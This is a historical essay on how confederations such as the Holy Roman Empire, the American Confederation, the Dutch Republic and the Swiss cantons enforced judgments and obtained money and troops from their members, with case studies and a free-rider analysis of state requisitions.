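The Diet of Worms also founded the Imperial Chamber Court. Ranieri (2012), in *Reichskammergericht (Imperial Chamber Court)*, describes the court as compensation for the lost right to feud. The estates wanted it to be independent of the emperor. From 1507 they nominated candidates for its bench, and from the middle of the century the judges generally chose among them by having each draft an opinion on a case. The founders had meant to reserve half the seats for nobles, but nobles without legal training soon proved unable to do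 the work.

An imperial prosecutor or the injured party could bring a case for breach of the peace. The court also heard civil appeals from the territories' own courts, unless the ruler held a privilege that barred such appeals. Even a privileged ruler had to answer to the court if his judges refused to hear a case or delayed it unreasonably. Subjects could therefore sue their own princes, and many did. These suits were slow and often ended in a settlement, but Ranieri credits them with keeping princes within imperial law.

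The other supreme court, the Aulic Council, sat at the emperor's residence, and he appointed almost all its members. Its powers overlapped with the Chamber Court's, so plaintiffs could often choose between them. The emperor sometimes used the Council to direct the Chamber Court. In July 1618 the Chamber Court ordered Hamburg to pay overdue imperial taxes, and when the city did not pay, the Council told the court to begin enforcement. The Council also sent commissions to manage the finances of bankrupt principalities. The American Interest compares these commissions to the officials whom international creditors sent to Greece during the eurozone crisis.

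### The Circles and the ordinance of 1555

Neither court had soldiers. By 1512 Maximilian had grouped most of the Empire into ten regions called Circles, each usually led by its highest-ranking secular prince and highest-ranking churchman. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Imperial Circles (c. 1512)*, their work included keeping the peace, enforcing the Chamber Court's verdicts, supervising the mints and raising troops.

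In 1555 the Diet passed an ordinance on who had to act when a member defied a judgment. The court sent its order to the princes who directed the offender's Circle, and an officer called the Circle colonel summoned soldiers from the Circle's members. If they were too few, neighbouring Circles had to join in, up to five in total. If five were not enough, the matter went to a committee representing the whole Empire. The offender had to pay the costs.

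The ordinance had an early success in 1567. Duke Johann Friedrich II of Saxony had sheltered an outlawed knight, Wilhelm von Grumbach, who was pursuing one of the last great feuds. Elector August of Saxony besieged the duke in Gotha on the Empire's behalf and captured both men. August belonged to a rival branch of the family and had good reasons to want the duke removed.

Enforcement by the members was cheap, and it gave the emperor no standing army to use against them. But the enforcers were neighbours, who might want the offender's land or prefer to stay at home.

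### A dispute over gambling at Spa

We can follow the whole procedure in Liège, a prince-bishopric in what is now Belgium. The prince-bishop had given certain gaming houses in the resort of Spa a monopoly, and in 1785 a businessman named Noël-Joseph Levoz challenged it by opening a rival house. *La Reichskammergericht face à la Révolution liégeoise* traces the cases that followed, which ran simultaneously in Liège and at the Chamber Court until 1787. The lawsuits soon became a dispute about the bishop's powers and whether he could make such rules without the consent of Liège's estates.

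On 18 August 1789, five weeks after the fall of the Bastille, an uprising broke out in Liège. Prince-Bishop Hoensbroeck conceded far-reaching reforms and then fled to Trier. According to History Files, the Chamber Court condemned the revolution and ordered the princes of the Westphalian Circle to restore the old government.

Three princes directed that Circle, each through a lesser title: the king of Prussia as duke of Cleves, the Elector Palatine as duke of Jülich, and the Elector of Cologne as prince-bishop of Münster. According to Bechtold's review of *Revolution und Reaktion im Reich*, Simon Reuter's 2018 book on the affair, Prussia pressed ahead of the others, wanting both to appear as the Empire's peacekeeper and to place a barrier between the Austrian Netherlands and Cologne, whose elector was a Habsburg.

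Prussian troops occupied Liège from November 1789, and the rebels let them in without a fight. The Prussians tried to mediate rather than carry out the court's order. They offered terms under which revolutionary magistrates could stand for office again and a regency would govern in the bishop's place while Liège reformed its constitution. Hoensbroeck called the intervention illegal.

The Elector of Cologne, Maximilian Franz, had far fewer soldiers than Prussia, so he challenged it on procedure, complaining to the Diet that Prussia had ignored the rules for enforcing a judgment. Prussia could not get its conduct approved afterwards and withdrew in April 1790. Reuter gives Maximilian Franz's campaign much of the credit. Prussia was also manoeuvring against Austria that spring, so legal embarrassment was probably not its only reason for leaving.

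Cologne and its neighbours then sent their own troops, and the rebels repeatedly defeated them. When the electors chose Leopold II as emperor that autumn, they agreed that he would use forces from the Austrian Netherlands to deal with Liège. His troops entered the city on 12 January 1791 and restored the bishop, almost seventeen months after the uprising.

Reuter concludes that the constitution was structurally overstretched by 1790, though its members still made a real effort to act through it. Cologne's appeal to the rules helped get Prussia, a much stronger power, out of a territory that Prussia wanted. But after Prussia left, the court's order had no effect until another great power decided to enforce it.

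### Taking religion out of the majority's hands

The courts needed the trust of both sides in a dispute, and the Reformation nearly destroyed that trust. By the middle of the sixteenth century many princes and cities were Lutheran, but Catholics still had a majority in the Diet. After two wars the parties agreed on the Religious Peace of Augsburg in 1555, at the same Diet that passed the ordinance on enforcement. Catholic and Lutheran estates promised not to attack each other over religion. A prince could choose either faith for his territory, and subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave. In 1586, according to *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)*, the law professor Joachim Stephan summed up the rule as "whose the regime, his the religion".

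The text, printed in German History in Documents and Images' *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, left several disputes unsettled:

- It protected Catholics and Lutherans only. Within a decade the Elector Palatine, one of the leading princes, had adopted Calvinism.
- Bishops who became Protestant had to give up their offices and lands. The two sides never agreed to this. The text admits as much, and King Ferdinand imposed the rule on the emperor's authority.
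- The Chamber Court could not hear suits over certain church property that Protestants had seized before 1552. The text gave less guidance on later seizures.
- Cities with both religions had to keep both, but the text did not explain what should happen if one group came to dominate the council and the streets.

For about thirty years the courts handled many of these quarrels, but then reviews of the Chamber Court's judgments broke down. In 1588 the emperor suspended the annual inspection that carried out these reviews, because the Lutheran governing the archbishopric of Magdeburg was due to take part and Catholics did not recognise his right to the post. A committee took over the work, but its Protestant members walked out around 1600 over judgments that ordered the return of four monasteries. More religious cases went instead to the Aulic Council, which Protestants regarded as the emperor's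 tool.

The Thirty Years' War began in 1618 with a revolt in Bohemia. By 1629 Emperor Ferdinand II was winning, and his general Albrecht von Wallenstein had raised an enormous army for him. That year Ferdinand ordered Protestants to return all the church property they had taken since 1552. CCEL, an online library of Christian texts, notes that supporters of this policy wanted a general decree rather than a law of the Diet or ordinary lawsuits. This was plain encroachment, and the emperor attempted it once he had a large enough army. The electors, including the Catholic ones, were alarmed and made him dismiss Wallenstein in 1630. The war continued until 1648, with Sweden and France fighting on German soil.

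The Peace of Westphalia ended it with two procedural rules that lasted longer. One was a reference date. Under the treaty text in German History in Documents and Images, whoever had held a church, a monastery or a right to worship on 1 January 1624 kept it or got it back. Judges could settle such a case from parish records and witnesses without deciding whose doctrine was true. Religious houses with members of both faiths had to keep the same proportion of each as on that date. Four cities, including Augsburg, divided their public offices equally between Catholics and Protestants.

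The 1624 date also protected people from their own rulers. A prince who converted could no longer make his subjects convert with him. Those who had no right to worship in 1624 could still pray at home and send their children to schools of their own faith elsewhere, though their ruler could order them to emigrate. Calvinists gained the same rights as Lutherans, but smaller sects still had none. The Habsburgs exempted most of their lands.

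The other rule was that when the Diet divided into a Catholic and a Protestant party, neither could outvote the other, and they had to reach a friendly agreement. This applied to religion and to any other matter on which the estates could not act as one body, so a party could block almost anything by declaring it religious.

Schmidt, in *The Peace of Westphalia as fundamental law of the complementary Empire-State*, acknowledges that separate voting could have brought the Diet to a standstill. In practice the parties used it only a few times. They usually settled beforehand or dropped the question, because both wanted the Diet to continue. The Chamber Court had a similar balance, with 26 judges from the emperor and the Catholic estates and 24 from the Protestants. Religious quarrels continued for another 150 years, but they did not cause another general war in the Empire.

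The treaty also renewed the ban on private force. An injured party first had to try peaceful means. If the dispute was still unresolved after three years, everyone who had joined the peace had to help that party "with word and deed".

### Donauwörth, Mecklenburg and Prussia

Liège was a fairly late test of whether members would carry out a judgment. Three earlier cases had very different results.

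Donauwörth was a free city on the Danube where Protestants had gradually come to dominate a small Catholic minority. In 1606 a crowd broke up a Catholic procession, and in 1607 Emperor Rudolf II put the city under the imperial ban. Donauwörth belonged to the Swabian Circle, where the Protestant duke of Württemberg was a leading member. Rudolf bypassed him and assigned enforcement of the ban to Duke Maximilian of Bavaria, a Catholic neighbour from another Circle. Maximilian occupied the city and billed it for the expense. When it could not pay, he kept it as security and made it Catholic.

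The judgment had a legal basis because the peace of 1555 required the city to let both religions continue. Protestants saw only that the emperor had bypassed the proper enforcer and that a free city had become Bavarian. They walked out of the Diet in 1608, and several of them formed a military alliance, the Protestant Union. Maximilian organised a Catholic League in response, and both alliances were in place when war broke out in 1618.

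In Mecklenburg, on the Baltic coast, Duke Karl Leopold wanted a standing army and taxed his nobles without their consent. They sued him in the Aulic Council. In 1717 Emperor Charles VI told the duke of Brunswick-Wolfenbüttel and the Elector of Hanover, who was also King George I of Great Britain, to enforce the council's judgments. Karl Leopold had married a niece of Tsar Peter the Great and had Russian troops to help him, so the enforcers waited until most of the Russians had left. They entered Mecklenburg early in 1719 and soon controlled most of the duchy.

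The enforcers then ended up running Mecklenburg. Hanover's records, catalogued by Archivportal-D, include files from an administration in Rostock that operated from 1719 to 1733. One file, *Rechtsstreit zwischen dem Schweineschneider Johann Heinrich Kniep in Güstrow*, concerns a pig gelder's dispute with a local guild over its refusal to admit him and over his mother's burial. It contains an order from the emperor to the king of Great Britain to enforce the gelder's claims.

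In 1728 the Aulic Council suspended Karl Leopold and appointed his brother to govern. The duke tried to regain power by force in 1733 and failed. A settlement of 1755 confirmed the nobles' privileges but did nothing for the serfs on their estates. Enforcement was expensive here too. Hanover and Prussia, which had joined the operation, held several districts as security for their costs. Hanover returned its districts in 1768 and Prussia in 1787.

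Prussia itself became the target of enforcement when Frederick II invaded Saxony without warning in August 1756, the sort of attack that the law of 1495 prohibited. In January 1757 the Diet voted to raise an army against him, and the Aulic Council began proceedings to put him under the ban. Protestant members objected, citing their rights under the 1648 peace, and no ban followed.

The troops from the Circles joined a larger French army. On 5 November 1757, near Rossbach, some 41,000 French and imperial soldiers tried to march around about 22,000 Prussians. Frederick attacked while they were marching and won within two hours. He lost around 550 men, while his opponents lost about 10,000, most of them prisoners. Imperial troops kept fighting beside the Austrians and helped retake Dresden in 1759, but they never forced Prussia to submit. Frederick gave Saxony back in the peace of 1763 because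 all sides were exhausted. He kept Silesia, a rich province he had taken from Austria in the 1740s.

| Case | Target | Main enforcer | Enforcer's own interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donauwörth, 1607 | Free city | Bavaria | Territory and Catholic worship | Bavaria kept the city |
| Mecklenburg, from 1717 | Medium-sized duchy | Hanover and Brunswick | Influence in the north, and Russia kept out | The duke lost power and the duchy survived |
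| Liège, 1789–91 | Prince-bishopric in revolt | Prussia, then Cologne and its neighbours, then Austria | Prussia and Austria wanted control of the area | Austria restored the bishop |
| Prussia, from 1756 | European great power | Circle troops with France and Austria | Austria wanted Silesia back | Enforcement failed |

The target's strength largely determined whether enforcement was possible. Donauwörth had no chance against Bavaria. Karl Leopold could resist only while he had Russian help. Liège's rebels beat the minor princes but not Austria, and no combination of Circles could coerce Prussia.

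The enforcer's own interest mattered more to what happened afterwards. Princes seldom sent soldiers only out of respect for a court, so the system needed members with something to gain. Those members could then put their own gain ahead of enforcing the judgment. Hanover and Prussia were rivals in Mecklenburg, and each had reason to stop the other from keeping the duchy. Bavaria had no comparable rival in Donauwörth in 1607, and the emperor, who should have restrained it, had chosen it to enforce the judgment.

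The law was more than a pretext for self-interest. According to a review of Patrick Milton's *Intervention and State Sovereignty in Central Europe, 1500-1780*, he found that the rulers who intervened gave the same reasons in private letters as in public. They cared about the rights of German princes partly because those rights kept the Habsburgs weak. The four cases above are among the most dramatic. Most lawsuits concerned debts, inheritances, boundaries and taxes, and few required an army.

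### Was the Empire a failed state?

Lawyers could not fit the Empire into Aristotle's forms of government. In 1667 the jurist Samuel Pufendorf, writing under a pseudonym, called it an irregular body "similar to a monster". He thought it was stuck between a monarchy and a league of states, and that this would always cause conflict. James Madison later used the Empire as a warning to Americans. In the nineteenth century, historians such as Heinrich von Treitschke, who wanted Prussia to unite Germany, described the late Empire as a long decay.

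These critics could point to much evidence. The Empire failed to prevent the Thirty Years' War, which killed perhaps a fifth or more of its people. It never obtained a permanent tax. Its courts were notoriously slow, and a dispute over whether Hamburg was a free city lasted nearly four hundred years. Johann Wolfgang von Goethe, who worked at the Chamber Court as a young lawyer in 1772, recalled 20,000 unfinished cases. He wrote that the judges completed sixty a year while twice as many arrived.

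Since the 1960s most specialists have taken a kinder view of the Empire, and the historian Peter Wilson has argued for it most fully in English. Law & Liberty's *The Decentralized yet Durable Empire*, a review of his *Heart of Europe*, attributes the Empire's survival to agreements among many centres of power, which came to tolerate their differences instead of imposing uniformity. The reviewer, an American conservative who wants a weaker government in Washington, makes the Empire sound more harmonious than it was, but the case for its courts does not depend on that harmony.

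The Chamber Court received between 70,000 and 80,000 cases in its three centuries, and the Aulic Council probably received more. People would hardly have kept bringing suits if the courts were useless. The backlog Goethe described is also weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because plaintiffs often wanted a temporary order or a stronger position in negotiations and let the case lapse once they had it. Still, the number of lawsuits is better evidence of demand for justice than of how often people obeyed the courts. Haferkamp makes the more cautious claim that the Chamber Court turned political conflicts into legal and scholarly ones.

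History of the Germans (2026), a podcast, suggests that modern Germans' readiness to take their government to court goes back partly to these institutions. That is plausible but hard to test, because the podcast also credits the constitution of 1949.

The survival of tiny members is better evidence. Zell am Harmersbach, a small free town in the Black Forest mentioned in the Westphalian treaties, was still a free town 150 years later, though any neighbouring prince could easily have seized it. Schmidt credits the 1648 settlement with preventing large members from annexing small ones. Outside the Empire, by contrast, Austria, Prussia and Russia divided up all of Poland between 1772 and 1795.

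Law was only part of the explanation. Austria and Prussia also wanted to stop each other from growing by absorbing bishoprics and towns, and the imperial constitution gave each a respectable way to object. Wilson's *Prussia's Relations with the Holy Roman Empire, 1740-1786* (2008) describes Frederick II as scornful of the Diet and has him comparing a prince's envoy there to a dog barking at the moon. Yet Wilson finds that even Frederick relied on the constitution, using it from early in his reign to protect Prussia's exposed provinces and restrain the Habsburgs. In 1785 he formed a league of princes against Emperor Joseph II, who wanted to acquire Bavaria.

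Critics who follow Pufendorf are right that the Empire could not discipline its strongest members. Wilson and the historians who agree with him give a better account of the other members, especially after 1648. A weak abbey or town was much better off with a slow court and a few jealous neighbours than it would have been as an independent state without either.

### How the Empire ended

By the late eighteenth century, the two strongest members had become too powerful for the Empire's common institutions to restrain. The Habsburgs had conquered Hungary and held more land outside the Empire than inside it. The Hohenzollerns took their royal title from Prussia, which also lay outside the Empire. Both could fight a European war without the other members' help and make peace without their consent.

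War with revolutionary France began in 1792. Prussia made a separate peace in 1795 and took much of northern Germany out of the war with it. Austria fought on and lost, and in a treaty of 1801 the Empire ceded to France all its land west of the Rhine. Hereditary princes who lost territory there were to receive compensation elsewhere in the Empire. The bishoprics, abbeys and free cities, which had no dynasties and hardly any soldiers, were the obvious source.

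France and Russia drew up a plan, a committee of the Diet worked out the details, and in 1803 the Diet and the emperor approved it. More than a hundred territories disappeared, and about three million people got a new ruler. Almost all the church states and all but six of the free cities lost their independence. Many princes received far more than they had lost. Baden gained over seven times as much land as it had given up, including Zell am Harmersbach.

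The redistribution is strong evidence that rivalry among the great powers had protected the small members at least as much as law had. Once those powers agreed on how to divide the small members, the courts could not stop them, and the Diet gave the division legal form. The redistribution also removed the weakest territories, which Wilson notes could not have survived without the Empire and had generally cooperated with the emperor. The larger princes who absorbed them needed an emperor much less.

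Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia at Austerlitz in December 1805. The following July, sixteen German princes joined a confederation under his protection and left the Empire. Francis II gave up the imperial crown on 6 August 1806 and declared the Empire dissolved, partly to keep Napoleon from taking the title. The Chamber Court and the Aulic Council closed with it. When the powers that had defeated Napoleon set up the German Confederation in 1815, they did not restore the bishoprics and abbeys.

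## Confederations and dependence on members for money and troops

A Habsburg emperor could draw on the income and soldiers of Austria when the members of the Holy Roman Empire sent nothing, but the American Congress of the 1780s had no comparable territory of its own. Thirteen British colonies had gone to war with Britain in 1775, and their delegates drew up a constitution, the *Articles of Confederation*, which was in force from March 1781 until 1789. Under Article II, each state kept "its sovereignty, freedom and independence". Congress alone could decide on war and peace, and it could borrow money and set the size of the army. But it could not tax or draft anyone, so it had to send each state a request, called a requisition, for money and men.

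### How requisitions worked

Congress estimated what it needed for the year and divided the total into state quotas. Each state legislature was supposed to levy its own taxes and forward the money. The Articles based troop quotas on the number of white inhabitants and money quotas on the value of land and buildings. The states never finished valuing their land, so Congress used rough estimates. Its April 1783 plan to raise an extra $1.5 million a year, which the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (CSAC) prints as *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties*, gave Virginia the largest quota, $256,487, followed by Massachusetts with $224,427. Georgia had the smallest, $16,030.

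In the first years of the war, Congress had avoided the problem by printing money. By the spring of 1780, according to Financial History (2017), its notes were worth a fortieth of their face value, and Congress offered to redeem $180 million of them for $4.5 million in coin. After that, few people would accept its notes, and Congress depended on the states and foreign lenders for money.

Estimates of how much the states paid differ. Financial History puts compliance at roughly 50 per cent in 1781 and 1782. *The Confederation*, an article on encyclopedia.com, cites a figure from Robert Morris, who ran Congress's finances, of 15 per cent of the $10 million that Congress requested in 1782 and 1783. The two figures can hardly measure the same thing. Morris was probably counting money that had reached him, while the higher figure may include goods and late payments.

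The decline after the war is clearer. In 1785 Congress asked for $3 million, four times the previous year's request. The legislatures of New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore it, according to a Macmillan textbook. The legal scholar Calvin Johnson notes in *Impost Begat Convention* that no state paid anything toward the requisition of 1786.

The states did somewhat better at supplying soldiers. Henry Knox, the secretary of war, reported in 1790 that Congress had asked for about 76,000 men for 1777 and received about 35,000. For 1781 it had asked for about 33,000 and received about 13,000. From 1777 to 1783, by his figures, Congress received roughly half the men it requested for the regular army.

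The army suffered badly from the shortages. The political scientist Keith Dougherty writes in *The Mystery of State Contribution* (2000) that about 10,000 soldiers died in camp from starvation, wounds or disease, and that men at Valley Forge tried to get nourishment from the soles of their boots. Poverty explains part of the shortfall during the war but not afterward, when Dougherty finds in *The History of State Compliance* (2000) that the states were better able to raise money and less willing to hand it over.

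### The free-rider problem

Every state wanted an army and hoped the others would pay for it. Suppose each unit of money paid to Congress buys defence worth three units, shared equally among the thirteen states. A state that pays one unit gets back 3/13 of a unit, or about 0.23, from its own payment and so loses about 0.77. But if all thirteen pay one unit, each receives three and gains two.

| Other states that pay | Net gain if this state pays | Net gain if it withholds |
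|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.77 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 1.85 |
| 12 | 2.00 | 2.77 |

In every row, a state does better by 0.77 if it withholds. Five states paying together would be slightly better off than if nobody paid, but any one of them could do better still by withholding.

If the benefits are unequal, a state will pay on its own only when it receives more than a third of the total, since each unit it spends produces three units of benefit. No American state came close to that share. Virginia's quota in 1783 was 17 per cent of the total, and if its share of the benefit was similar, it would have got back about half of what it paid. Dougherty (2000) uses a more general model in *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* and concludes that typically one state or none should have contributed.

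Yet the states did contribute, and they gave a good deal during the war. Dougherty argues that they did so because Congress also supplied benefits that stayed within a single state. In *State Contributions and Private Interests* (2000), he compares each state's payments with how near the Continental army was and how much federal debt the state's citizens held. States were more likely to fill their quotas when the army was close by or their citizens had lent Congress money. A nearby army protected the state's farms, and bondholders wanted Congress to be able to pay them interest. In the example above, a local benefit worth 0.8 units would turn a loss of 0.77 into a small gain.

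Contributions of troops followed a similar pattern. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) compares two explanations from the time for why states helped. The Federalists, who supported the new Constitution, said that states helped when the army protected their own interests, while the Anti-Federalists said that states acted out of duty to the union. The data mostly support the Federalist explanation.

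This also helps explain why payments collapsed after 1783. Congress disbanded nearly all of the army, and several states, including Pennsylvania, began paying the interest on federal bonds that their own citizens held. Those states then had little reason to send Congress money for soldiers or bondholders.

In 1786, indebted farmers in western Massachusetts, some of them led by a former army captain named Daniel Shays, closed the courts that were seizing their property. Congress voted to enlarge its tiny army and asked the states for money, but hardly any arrived. Cain and Dougherty (1999), in *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion*, find that the states had enough resources to fund a national force. Massachusetts finally raised its own force with loans from wealthy Boston residents, who had good reason to fear the rebels.

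The economist Russell Sobel (1999) rejects much of this account. He argues that requisitions worked better than their reputation suggests, because the states paid a larger share of what Congress requested than they collected of their own taxes. That share was also larger than the new federal government collected of its early taxes. His comparison helps correct the idea that the Articles were uniquely bad at raising money, but paying Congress's creditors depended on the total raised, not just the compliance rate. By the end of 1791 the new federal government had taken in about $4.4 million, nearly all from import duties, whereas Morris had received around $1.5 million for 1782 and 1783. In a 2001 reply, *Defending the Articles of Confederation*, Dougherty accepts that the contributions were sizeable and says that his theory of local benefits explains them.

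People at the time said that states cared about fairness as well as saving money. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut said that some states had paid at first and stopped when they saw that they were carrying the whole burden. A purely selfish state would not care whether the others paid, because it would be better off withholding its money either way. The states he described were willing to pay a fair share but not to be taken advantage of, so they needed assurance that the others would pay too, and Congress could not provide it.

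### How one state could block the remedy

Congress tried to end its dependence on the states for money by getting a tax of its own. In February 1781 it asked them for the power to collect a 5 per cent duty on imports, known as the impost. This required an amendment to the Articles, which every state had to approve. By the autumn of 1782 only Rhode Island was holding out. Its legislature said that a federal tax would violate the state's sovereignty. Congress was still trying to persuade Rhode Island when Virginia withdrew its consent.

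In its second attempt, in April 1783, Congress made several concessions. The duty would expire after 25 years, and Congress could spend the proceeds only on war debts. The states would appoint the collectors, though only Congress could dismiss them. Congress also asked the states to set aside other taxes of their own choosing to raise the extra $1.5 million a year. None of it would take effect until all thirteen states had accepted the whole plan. Alexander Hamilton thought the plan too weak and voted against it.

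This time the obstacle was New York, which had its own duty on goods entering its harbour. Johnson says this duty supplied between a third and over half of the state's revenue. Many of the goods went on to New Jersey and Connecticut, so people there were paying New York's taxes. In 1786 New York offered to accept the federal duty if its own officials and courts administered the duty and the state could pay Congress in its newly printed paper money. Dutch lenders would not take that money, and Congress treated the offer as a refusal. New Jersey had already announced that it would pay no more requisitions until every state accepted the federal duty.

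A state could do more harm with its veto than by withholding its own share, because the veto could stop the other twelve from fixing the problem. Rhode Island, whose share of the 1783 quotas was about 2 per cent, had used its veto this way in 1782. Ordinary business was also difficult because major measures needed nine of the thirteen votes, as John Lovett and Grant Ferguson explain in a chapter of Hall and Witcher's *Public Choice Analyses of American Economic History* (2018). A state whose delegates were absent or evenly split in effect voted no.

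Lovett and Ferguson think the plan of 1783 came very close to passing, and that if it had passed, the states would have had much less reason to replace the Articles. Johnson agrees, and quotes Hamilton's summary, "Impost begat Convention". They may be right about the politics, although the plan would have left Congress dependent on the states for the other $1.5 million a year. By December 1785 Madison no longer wanted a partial remedy, because he feared a temporary measure would get in the way of a permanent one.

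The states that refused were selfish, but they also had an argument. Abraham Yates, a New York politician, accused Congress of trying to enlarge its power just as British ministers had enlarged the Crown's. A legislature that pays the centre each year can stop paying if the centre oversteps, but it loses that check once the centre has its own tax. The Confederation did keep central authority narrow. Congress hardly ever interfered in a state's internal affairs, and it had no means of doing so.

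It also kept the peace fairly well. Connecticut and Pennsylvania both claimed the Wyoming Valley, in what is now north-eastern Pennsylvania, and their settlers had fought there. A court formed under the Articles awarded the valley to Pennsylvania in December 1782, and Connecticut accepted the decision though nobody could have forced it to. But settlers and Pennsylvania's militia later clashed over who owned the farms.

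### Madison's argument against coercing states

Madison first thought that Congress should be able to make states pay. In March 1781 he served on a committee that proposed letting Congress use the army and navy against states that failed in their duties. *Coercive Powers Amendment* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2015) describes this and several similar schemes. Madison told Thomas Jefferson that two or three armed ships stationed off a state's coast would be enough. Congress did not adopt the proposal. In 1786 it considered milder penalties, including a charge of 10 per cent a year on late payments, according to the Tax Foundation, but Congress never sent the proposals to the states.

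By 1787 Madison had changed his mind. That April, before the convention that wrote the Constitution, he listed the faults of the Articles in a memorandum, *Vices of the Political System of the United States*. The first was the states' failure to pay. He thought it followed naturally from having many members with independent authority, and he said that every similar confederacy had suffered from it. He also listed states breaking treaties, states trespassing on each other's rights, and the lack of penalties for breaking Congress's laws. At the convention he said that using force against a state would look more like declaring war than punishing an offence, and that the state under attack would probably consider the union dissolved.

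Hamilton set out the argument in *Federalist 15* and *16* later that year:

1. A law needs a penalty, or it is only advice.
2. A government can impose penalties through courts or through armed force.
3. Courts can fine or imprison a person, but they cannot arrest a state.
4. Force is therefore the only penalty left against a state, and using it means war.

In *Federalist 16*, which CSAC also prints, Hamilton predicted that states which had paid would be more likely to copy the defaulters than go to war with them, and "the guilt of all would thus become the security of all". It would also be hard to know when force was fair, because a state that did not want to pay could always say that it was unable to, and nobody could easily prove otherwise.

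Hamilton's remedy was for the central government to act directly on individuals. If a merchant does not pay customs duties, an officer can sue him and a court can seize his goods, so the government does not need to send an army against a state. The change also makes obstruction more visible. Under the Articles of Confederation, a state legislature could defeat a measure by doing nothing. If federal officers collect the money themselves, a legislature that wants to stop them has to pass an act against them or resist them openly, and Hamilton expected citizens and judges to object to that.

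The Constitution followed this plan. Thomas Sargent's *United States Then, Europe Now* (2012) credits it with solving the fiscal crisis by moving the power to levy tariffs from the states to the centre. When farmers in western Pennsylvania rose against a federal tax on whiskey in 1794, President Washington led nearly 13,000 militiamen towards them and the rising dissolved. The federal government was punishing individual tax evaders rather than fighting the state of Pennsylvania. Its power over individuals helped much less when state governments organised the resistance. Eleven states seceded in 1860 and 1861, and the war to bring them back killed more than 600,000 people.

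### The precedents Madison cited

In *Federalist 18* to *20* (Project Gutenberg edition), Madison supported the argument with the history of confederations in ancient Greece, Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands. He drew on notes he had made in 1786 from books that Jefferson sent him from Paris. Some of his examples remain more convincing than others.

Madison's first example was the Amphictyonic Council, a body of Greek peoples that met at Delphi and Thermopylae. In the 350s BC it fined the Phocians for farming land that belonged to Apollo's temple. They refused to pay and seized Delphi. Athens and Sparta took their side, and their enemies eventually called in Philip of Macedon, who defeated the Phocians after a ten-year war and came to dominate Greece. The story suits Madison's argument because the war began with an attempt to punish a member. But historians now regard the council mainly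 as a religious association that looked after shrines. It was never Greece's common government, so it is weak evidence about how such governments fail.

The Achaean League, a union of cities in southern Greece, fits the pattern even less well. Its cities shared laws, weights and measures and elected a common general, and Madison himself admired it. Rome encouraged members to leave and then destroyed the league in 146 BC, and it might have destroyed a tighter union too.

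Madison was better informed about Germany, and he used the case of Donauwörth to show what happened when one member of the Empire enforced a judgment against another. But he underrated the imperial courts, which settled many disputes without an army.

Madison's remarks on the Dutch qualify his claim that coercing a member of a confederation means war. Dutch provinces that paid their quotas sometimes collected the arrears of others "at the point of the bayonet". He called this dreadful but practicable where one member was stronger than all the rest together and several of the others were too small to resist. He thought it impossible in a union with several members of similar strength, such as the American one. Whether his claim holds therefore depends on how power is distributed among the members, which differed greatly across the three confederations below.

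### The Dutch Republic and the province that paid for it

Provinces of the Netherlands rebelling against Philip II of Spain formed the Union of Utrecht in 1579. Seven of them became the Dutch Republic, which lasted until 1795. On paper it was as weak as the American Confederation. Each province had one vote in the States General, the common assembly, and decisions on war, peace and new taxes required unanimity. Delegates often had to go home for instructions before voting. The central treasury was small, and the Huygens Institute's *Provincial Finances of the Dutch Republic 1572-1795* describes the provinces' finances as far more important to the working of the state.

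The Republic also relied on quotas. A central council worked out each province's share of the common expenses and asked the provincial assemblies to agree to it. George Edmundson's *History of Holland*, available from Authorama, gives the shares settled in 1612: 57.1 per cent for Holland, 11.4 for Friesland, 11 for Zeeland, 5.5 each for Utrecht and Groningen, and 3.5 for Overijssel. Holland bore an even larger share of the cost of the navy.

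Holland's size largely removed the free-rider problem. If its share of the benefit matched its quota, each unit it paid in the earlier example would return about 1.7 units to Holland alone, so it would have paid for defence even if every other province had shirked. Because investors trusted its credit, it could also advance money for the other provinces and demand repayment later. The Union also had its own revenue from customs duties, which five admiralty boards collected to pay for warships. Merchants evaded much of this tax, but it was the kind that Rhode Island and New York denied to Congress.

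A habit of compromise also helped the Dutch Republic function. According to an article in the Dutch historical journal *Bijdragen en Mededelingen betreffende de Geschiedenis der Nederlanden*, this habit began among Holland's merchants and governing families during the crisis years of 1572 and 1573 and became characteristic of the whole Republic. The princes of Orange, who usually served as stadtholder in most provinces and commanded the army, provided some of the leadership that the constitution did not.

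The arrangement left the rest of the Republic dependent on Holland. After Spain made peace in 1648, Holland wanted to save money by cutting the army, and in 1650 it began dismissing troops on its payroll without the other provinces' consent. The stadtholder, William II, arrested six of Holland's leading politicians and sent an army against Amsterdam. The city closed its gates and then reached a settlement. William died of smallpox that November, and Holland and most of the other provinces left the stadtholder's office empty for over twenty years, during which Holland led the Republic.

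The Dutch Republic eventually ran short of money. *The Political Economy of the Dutch Republic* finds that the Republic's institutions compared well with the rest of Europe until at least 1670, but that the Republic was much less impressive in the eighteenth century. Long wars against Louis XIV of France left Holland with enormous debts, and it could no longer afford to cover for the other provinces. In 1715 the Union's treasury stopped payments for nine months. Simon van Slingelandt, a senior official, proposed giving the central council the power to make provinces pay, but the other provinces could still veto reform, and an assembly of the provinces rejected the idea.

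The Republic avoided war for most of the following decades. Britain defeated it at sea in the early 1780s, Prussian troops suppressed a reform movement in 1787, and French troops overran it in the winter of 1794–95. Dutch revolutionaries replaced it with a unitary state in 1798 and merged the provinces' debts.

### The Swiss cantons and the war of 1847

No Swiss canton could pay for the others or dominate them as Holland did in the Dutch Republic, not even Bern, the largest, or Zurich, which was rich. The cantons built up their union from about 1300 through a series of overlapping alliances, and it had thirteen members from 1513. Their assembly, the Diet, had no treasury, army or permanent court. Madison thought the union hardly counted as a confederacy, but it survived until 1798, far longer than the American confederation.

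One reason was that it needed little. Cantonal militias did the fighting, so the Diet had no standing army to pay, and the mountains made much of the country hard to invade. The cantons were individually weak and had the Habsburgs on one side and France on another. In 1647, with the Thirty Years' War near their borders, they agreed on fixed contingents for a common defence force. Several Catholic cantons withdrew once the danger had passed, shirking much as the American states did after 1783.

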